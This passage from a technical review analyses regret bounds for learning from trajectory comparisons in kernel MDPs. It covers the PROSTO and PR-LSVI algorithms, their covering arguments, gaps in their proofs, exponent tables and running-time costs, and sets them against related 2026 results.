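Keeping more features reduces this only if β_p exceeds 3, which means that ν exceeds d.

| Features kept | Error, β_p = 3.5 | Error × D, β_p = 3.5 | Error, β_p = 1.5 | Error × D, β_p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Even for β_p = 3.5, the result would be weak. PR-LSVI's bound contains the terms D³√T and D^(17/2), so D can grow only slowly with T. With H and κ held constant, the best choice of D gives regret of order T^0.97, so halving the average regret per round would take about 34 billion times as many rounds.

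A published result for learners that observe rewards has the same threshold. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (Maran, Metelli and colleagues, 2024) represents smooth MDPs using a finite set of orthogonal (Legendre) polynomials as features over the whole space. One of its two algorithms runs in polynomial time and has regret of order T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+d)), which is sublinear only if ν exceeds d. Balancing a linear-MDP regret bound of D^(3/2)√T against an approximation error multiplied by D gives this exponent.

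The amplification factor determines the threshold. If the factor were √D, the heuristic would require only β_p > 2, or ν > d/2. The paper's other algorithm has that threshold but is computationally inefficient. Both calculations describe only what these proofs can guarantee, so truncation could still work for rough kernels.

### Limits of the linear assumption

As noted earlier, Lee and Oh found that the number of features in a linear MDP may have to grow with the number of states, so staying with linear MDPs and choosing better features may not be a good alternative to using kernels.

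In a linear MDP with S states, the number of features d must be at least S/U if each state-action pair can lead to at most U states and every state can be reached from some pair. The proof uses the transition matrix, which has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state. In a linear MDP, this matrix has rank at most d. We can pick rows one at a time so that each reaches at least one state that no earlier row reaches, and is therefore not a linear combination of the earlier rows. Since each row reaches at most U states, covering all S states takes at least S/U rows. These rows are linearly independent, so the rank is at least S/U, and so is d.

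Suppose the garden machine measures moisture and temperature at 100 levels each, and one step can lead to at most 25 of the 10,000 states. Then d is at least 400, and the factor d³ in PR-LSVI's bound is at least 64 million. If the machine also measures humidity at 100 levels, and one step can lead to at most 125 of the 1 million states, d is at least 8,000.

A kernel with infinitely many features avoids the limit on rank, but local transitions then require a large norm. When k(z, z) = 1, a function's values cannot exceed its norm. If moisture changes by at most 0.01 in one step, the next level lies in an interval of width 0.02, so its density is at least 50 somewhere. The norm bound for transitions must therefore be at least 50.

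Vakili and Olkhovskaya, and also Pavlovic and colleagues, set this bound to 1 and place states and actions in a unit cube. Taken literally, this would make the model trivial, because a density that never exceeds 1 on a region of volume 1 must equal 1 almost everywhere. The next state would then be uniformly distributed whatever the learner did. Vakili avoids this in his statement of the open problem by allowing any constant u. The norm bound for value functions then grows in proportion to u, and so does the R needed in the covering argument.

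## A kernel algorithm for trajectory comparisons

Like PR-LSVI, the PROSTO algorithm of Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao fits a reward function to past answers, adds random noise, and plans by value iteration. It differs mainly in how it explores the transitions and how strongly it regularises its estimates. Its regret bound is sublinear for every Matérn kernel, though only barely for rough ones.

### One round of PROSTO

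1. The learner fits a reward function θ̂ to all past answers by kernel logistic regression. The input for each answer is the difference x between the summed features of the two trajectories, and a penalty τ‖θ‖² keeps the norm of the fit small.
2. It draws two independent random functions, ξ and ξ′, from a Gaussian process with mean zero. The covariance between inputs z and z′ is β_r² φ(z)ᵀW⁻¹φ(z′), where W = τI + Σ xₜxₜᵀ and β_r is the confidence radius of the reward estimate.
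3. Using ξ, it works backwards from the last step and sets Q(z) = θ̂(z) + ξ(z) + v̂(z) + b(z). Here v̂ is the kernel ridge estimate of the next state's average value, with regularisation parameter λ, and b is a bonus for uncertainty about the transitions. It clips Q to a range that is symmetric around zero.
4. It repeats step 3 with ξ′ in place of ξ, which gives a second Q.
5. It runs the policy that picks the best action under each Q for one episode, and receives one comparison.

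The noise is largest where the learner has learned least from comparisons. Suppose the garden machine starts at moisture 0.3. In one trajectory it waters, the level rises to 0.9, and it waits. In the other it waits, rain raises the level to 0.9, and it waters. We use the squared-exponential kernel from the first section with τ = 1 and treat watering and waiting as unrelated. If β_r stays fixed, one comparison reduces the noise variance by 20% for watering at 0.3 and by 12% for watering at 0.4, which the machine never tried. The variance for watering at 0.6 hardly changes.

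PROSTO uses noise for the rewards, for the same reason as PR-LSVI. For the transitions, it can use an ordinary bonus for each state-action pair, because the learner observes every transition separately. PR-LSVI uses noise for both and needs two favorable noise draws at once, which its proof guarantees with a probability of only 2.5%. PROSTO needs only one, which has a probability of about 16%.

The optimism argument requires comparing the first policy with one that does not depend on ξ, and the second policy serves this purpose. PR-LSVI uses the previous round's policy as the comparison policy. PROSTO must plan twice per round, but its two policies have the same distribution, so a regret bound for one also holds for the other.

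The theorem's noise is much larger than the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Before the first comparison, its standard deviation at each input is at least 3Hκ, which is 57 for two-step episodes. The clipping range must be wide enough to accommodate this noise. After a million rounds with H = 2 and d = 2, the range is about ±2,600 at the first step, while true values lie between 0 and 2.

### Keeping the value functions coverable

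The proof still covers the whole class of value functions the learner might compute. Pavlovic and colleagues keep this class small enough in three ways.

The first is strong regularisation. Up to logarithms and factors of H, both λ and τ are of order T^(2/(β_p + 1)). Noise in the data then contributes a term of order √(Γ/λ) to a fitted function's norm, and this term shrinks like T^(−1/(2β_p)) instead of growing. The larger λ also resolves the circular problem with the bonus, because the covering number depends on the bonus multiplier divided by √λ, and this ratio stays bounded as T grows.

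The second measure deals with the Gaussian-process noise, which is too rough to belong to the RKHS. Pavlovic and colleagues show that, with high probability, the noise is within ε of a function in the RKHS that has a moderate norm.

This follows from the eigenfunction expansion. The sum of the first m terms of a draw from the prior has a finite norm of about √m, and the remaining terms add only about m^(−(β_p − 1)/2) at any input. Choosing m = ε^(−2/(β_p − 1)) makes this remainder about ε. For β_p = 3.5 and ε = 0.02, this requires about 22 terms, whose sum has a norm of about 5.

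The actual proof uses a 2008 theorem by van der Vaart and van Zanten, which derives such a set from the probability that a random function stays close to zero everywhere. To apply it after some comparisons, Pavlovic and colleagues use the fact that data can only reduce the variance. The noise is therefore at least as likely to stay close to zero as a draw from the prior multiplied by β_r/√τ. The resulting logarithm of the covering number is of order

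(β_r/(ε√τ))^(2/(β_p − 1)) + log(T/δ).

Since τ is large, β_r/√τ does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The noise is then no harder to cover than the fitted part of the value function.

The third measure is to choose ε together with λ. The best mesh ε balances the covering number against the error of ε√T and is of order T^(−(β_p − 1)/(2(β_p + 1))). At this value, √(log N(ε)), ε√T and √λ are all of order T^(1/(β_p + 1)). The table shows the settings after a million rounds, omitting constants, logarithms and factors of H and κ.

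| Quantity | β_p = 3.5 | β_p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh ε | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Regularisation λ | 460 | 63,000 |
| Confidence width | 22 | 250 |
| Information gain at this λ | 9 | 6 |

The logarithmic factor makes λ large in practice. The theorem sets λ = (log T)^(β_p) T^(2/(β_p + 1)), which is about 4.5 million for β_p = 3.5 and T = 1 million. With that λ, ridge regression would return only 18% of the average observed value, even if the learner had visited the same state-action pair in every round. For this kernel, λ is smaller than T only when T exceeds about 90 million rounds.

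### From optimism to a regret bound

The regret proof compares each policy with its opponent, as Wu and Sun's does:

1. With probability at least 0.159 minus a small error term, the first policy's estimated advantage over the second is at least the best policy's true advantage, up to an error of 2εH. The reward noise has to outweigh the error in the reward estimate, and the bonus takes care of the transitions.
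2. In the other rounds, the proof compares the actual noise with the most pessimistic noise allowed, as for PR-LSVI. This multiplies the regret bound by at most about 13, because the theorem requires δ to be at most a quarter of 0.159, or about 4%.
3. The remaining reward error concerns the difference between the two trajectories that the person compares, so the squared uncertainties add up to about the information gain.
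4. The bonuses for the transitions add up in the same way at each step of the episode.

The proof has two gaps in the covering argument, and both seem repairable. One is that a cover must not depend on the data, but the proof defines the thickened ball from the noise's current covariance, which changes after every comparison. This covariance never exceeds β_r²/τ times the original kernel, so a ball in the original RKHS, enlarged by the factor β_r/√τ, contains all the data-dependent balls and can be fixed in advance.

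The second gap concerns the most pessimistic noise in point 2. Pavlovic and colleagues choose this noise from all functions that satisfy a size bound, then apply the transition confidence bound to the resulting value function. The confidence bound holds only for value functions in the cover, and functions that satisfy only the size bound can be much rougher. Choosing the most pessimistic noise only from the thickened ball would solve this, since the actual noise lies there with high probability.

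### The guarantee

Theorem 4.1 says that, if δ is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ regret is at most of order

κ × max(H^(5/2) T^(1 − (β_p − 1)²/(2β_p(β_p + 1))), H³ T^(1 − (β_p − 1)/(2(β_p + 1)))),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term has the larger power of T, so it determines the rate. Its exponent is below 1 whenever β_p is above 1, which is true of every Matérn kernel.

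The factor H^(5/2) in the first term should probably be H³. The transition part of the bound is the product of H, the confidence width and √(ΓT), and the width includes 2ε√T. Since the proof sets ε proportional to H²κ, the transition part is proportional to H³κ. This correction does not change the power of T.

The table compares the exponent with earlier ones. It also shows how many times more rounds each bound requires to halve the average shortfall.

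| Setting | Exponent, ν = 2.5, d = 2 | Rounds to halve | Exponent, ν = 1.5, d = 6 | Rounds to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSTO, comparisons of trajectories | 0.80 | 33 times | 0.97 | 1.1 billion times |
| CINDERELLA, every reward observed | 0.72 | 12 times | 0.90 | 1,000 times |
| MR-LPF, comparisons of single choices | 0.64 | 7 times | 0.83 | 64 times |

PROSTO's exponent slowly approaches 1/2, the value for linear models, as the kernel becomes smoother. It reaches 0.6 only when ν is about 6.3 times d. For very rough kernels, the exponent is about 1 − (β_p − 1)²/4, so the guarantee is sublinear but almost useless.

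The factor κ weakens the bound further. For ν = 2.5 and d = 2, the stated bound falls below the trivial limit of HT only after about 16 million rounds with H = 2 and about 3 × 10²⁹ rounds with H = 10, where κ is 22,028. If κ were 4, its minimum, the figure for H = 10 would be about 40 billion. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The linear dependence on κ may be avoidable, since Pavlovic and colleagues note that their confidence bound is a special case of one with a better dependence on κ.

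### What the theorem assumes

Pavlovic and colleagues use the same reward function at every step of the episode. This is mainly a convenience. If rewards depended on the step, the learner could treat the step number as another input and give inputs from different steps zero similarity. The information gain would rise by at most a factor of H, and the noise and the regression would work as before.

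They also assume that the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded by a common constant. The calculation with m terms above and the usual bound on the information gain both rely on this assumption. It is standard, but even some infinitely smooth kernels violate it.

The learner must know the kernel, including its smoothness ν. Overestimating ν is risky because the true reward may then lie outside the assumed space, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Underestimating ν is safer because smoother functions also belong to the rougher Matérn spaces. The guarantee still holds, but with a different norm bound and a worse exponent. With d = 2, assuming ν = 1.5 when the true value is 2.5 raises the exponent from 0.80 to 0.87.

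The settings of λ, τ and ε depend on T, so the algorithm needs the number of rounds in advance. If that number is unknown, the algorithm can restart with T doubled each time it runs out of rounds, which weakens the guarantee by only a constant factor. As noted in the previous section, the norm bound of 1 on transitions is too strict to be taken literally, but a larger constant does not change the power of T in the guarantee.

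Finally, the theorem assumes that people follow the BTL model and compare total rewards. The kernel makes the reward function more flexible but does not relax this assumption. Even a rich kernel cannot represent a preference about the whole trajectory, such as wanting exactly one watering.

### Running time

Pavlovic and colleagues describe PROSTO as the first algorithm for this problem with both sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels and a running time polynomial in T. Both regressions are convex, and their number of unknowns grows in proportion to T. The harder tasks are drawing the noise and finding the action with the highest Q when actions are continuous.

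For both, they replace the continuous inputs with a grid. Let α be the smaller of ν and 1. A grid of T^(2d/α) points keeps the added regret to order H, and drawing the noise on it takes about T^(6d/α) operations per round. For ν = 2.5, this is T¹² when d = 2, or 10⁷² operations when T is a million, and T³⁶ when d = 6. The number of operations is polynomial in T but exponential in the number of inputs, and no computer could run the algorithm as described. A grid search for CINDERELLA would still take far more, over 10^11,000 operations.

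A much coarser grid would be enough for the regret bound. The proposed grid has an error of about 1/T at each step, but the regret bound is of order T^0.80, so an error of T^(−0.20) at each step would not change its order. With ν = 2.5 and d = 2, the coarser grid needs about T^0.4 points, or 240 after a million rounds, if we ignore constants and factors of H and κ. Drawing the noise would then take about 14 million operations. The regressions would become the bottleneck, since solving one exactly with a million data points takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

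### A small simulation

The paper's simulation has two state variables and one action variable, all between 0 and 1. The reward functions are Hartmann, Ackley and Branin, which are standard test functions for optimisation. Over five runs per experiment, the average regret fell as the number of rounds grew. In a plot of log regret against log rounds for Hartmann and Branin, the measured curve stayed below a line with the theorem's slope.

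This only weakly supports the theorem. The line leaves out κ, H and all constants, so its height means little. The simulation also barely tests planning. The next state follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, restricted to a square with sides of length 1, so it is nearly uniform whatever the learner does. Changing the action from 0 to 1 moves the average next state by only about 0.04 in each direction. A learner that ignored the future and maximised immediate reward would do almost as well as the best policy. The paper does not compare PROSTO with any other algorithm.

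### Why the best rate is still open

Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether PROSTO's regret bound can be made order-optimal, meaning that no algorithm could achieve a smaller power of T. They argue that the only known way to reach optimal rates, splitting the space into small regions, is incompatible with feedback on whole trajectories.

Most of the excess in PROSTO's exponent comes from learning the transitions. With a smaller τ, the reward part of the bound would have the same exponents as CINDERELLA, 0.72 for ν = 2.5 and d = 2, and 0.90 for ν = 1.5 and d = 6. The transition part would stay at 0.80 and 0.97 even if the learner observed every reward, because the largest term in the covering number comes from the transition bonus. Handling the Gaussian-process noise required a new argument, but the noise does not determine the final rate.

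Repeating the tuning under more favourable assumptions shows how much each part of the proof costs. The middle two rows are calculations, not theorems.

| Version of the argument | Exponent, ν = 2.5, d = 2 | Exponent, ν = 1.5, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PROSTO's proof | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Same proof if covering the bonus cost nothing | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Same proof if no cover were needed | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| MR-LPF for single choices | 0.64 | 0.83 |

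In October 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi settled the best possible power of T for learners that observe rewards, for Matérn and similar kernels. With d_S state variables and d_A action variables, the exponent is the larger of

(ν + d_A)/(2ν + d_A) and (ν + d_A + 3d_S/2)/(2ν + d_A + 2d_S).

The exponent is 0.63 for ν = 2.5 with one state variable and one action variable, and 0.75 for ν = 1.5 with three of each. Both are below the corresponding exponents for single choices, 0.64 and 0.83, which researchers had considered a natural candidate for the optimum. The single-choice rate is not a lower limit for kernel MDPs because the learner chooses only its actions. After the first step, random transitions spread the states out, so a large error confined to a tiny region of states rarely matters.

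Their algorithm, SOVI, avoids much of the covering problem because the value functions it uses for later steps never contain a bonus. They come from a fixed class of candidates with bounded norm, and SOVI discards those that contradict the data. The proof combines covers at many scales instead of choosing one mesh, which keeps the penalty for covering this class constant as T grows. But SOVI splits the space into cells, relies on observed rewards, and has to test infinitely many candidates. The fixed class does not depend on observing rewards, so it might carry over to comparisons.

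The lower bound of Hu and Simchi-Levi does not automatically apply to comparisons either, because their proof covers only learners that observe noisy rewards at each step. Learning from comparisons is probably at least as hard, since comparisons usually carry less information than rewards.

Two other papers from 2026 prove regret bounds for related problems. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that compares segments of trajectories and adds bonuses for uncertainty about rewards, transitions and future values. Unlike the kernel MDP, it assumes that the next state is a smooth function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. Its regret bound is of order Γ^(3/2)√T plus the accumulated error in the value estimates. For Matérn kernels, the first term is sublinear only if ν exceeds d. This holds in the first example, where the term grows roughly as T^0.93,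 but not in the second.

The theorem also assumes that the reward model's confidence intervals are correct, something PROSTO's analysis has to prove from the comparisons. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that the role of preference learning in their guarantees could be more explicit. Their practical version uses neural networks instead of kernels. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with answers generated from the true reward, its success rate averaged 76% during training, compared with 61% to 63% for three other methods. One of these was the same algorithm without the uncertainty bonuses or the optimistic choice of comparisons, so optimism seems to help in practice.

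In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, Mao, Fan and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T for an algorithm called RTPQ, which learns from comparisons of trajectories with general function classes. For a rough Matérn kernel, such a bound must almost certainly include a complexity factor that grows with T, because kernel MDPs include single-decision problems, where the best known rates are worse than √T. Whether the bound is sublinear for every Matérn kernel depends on how fast that factor grows.
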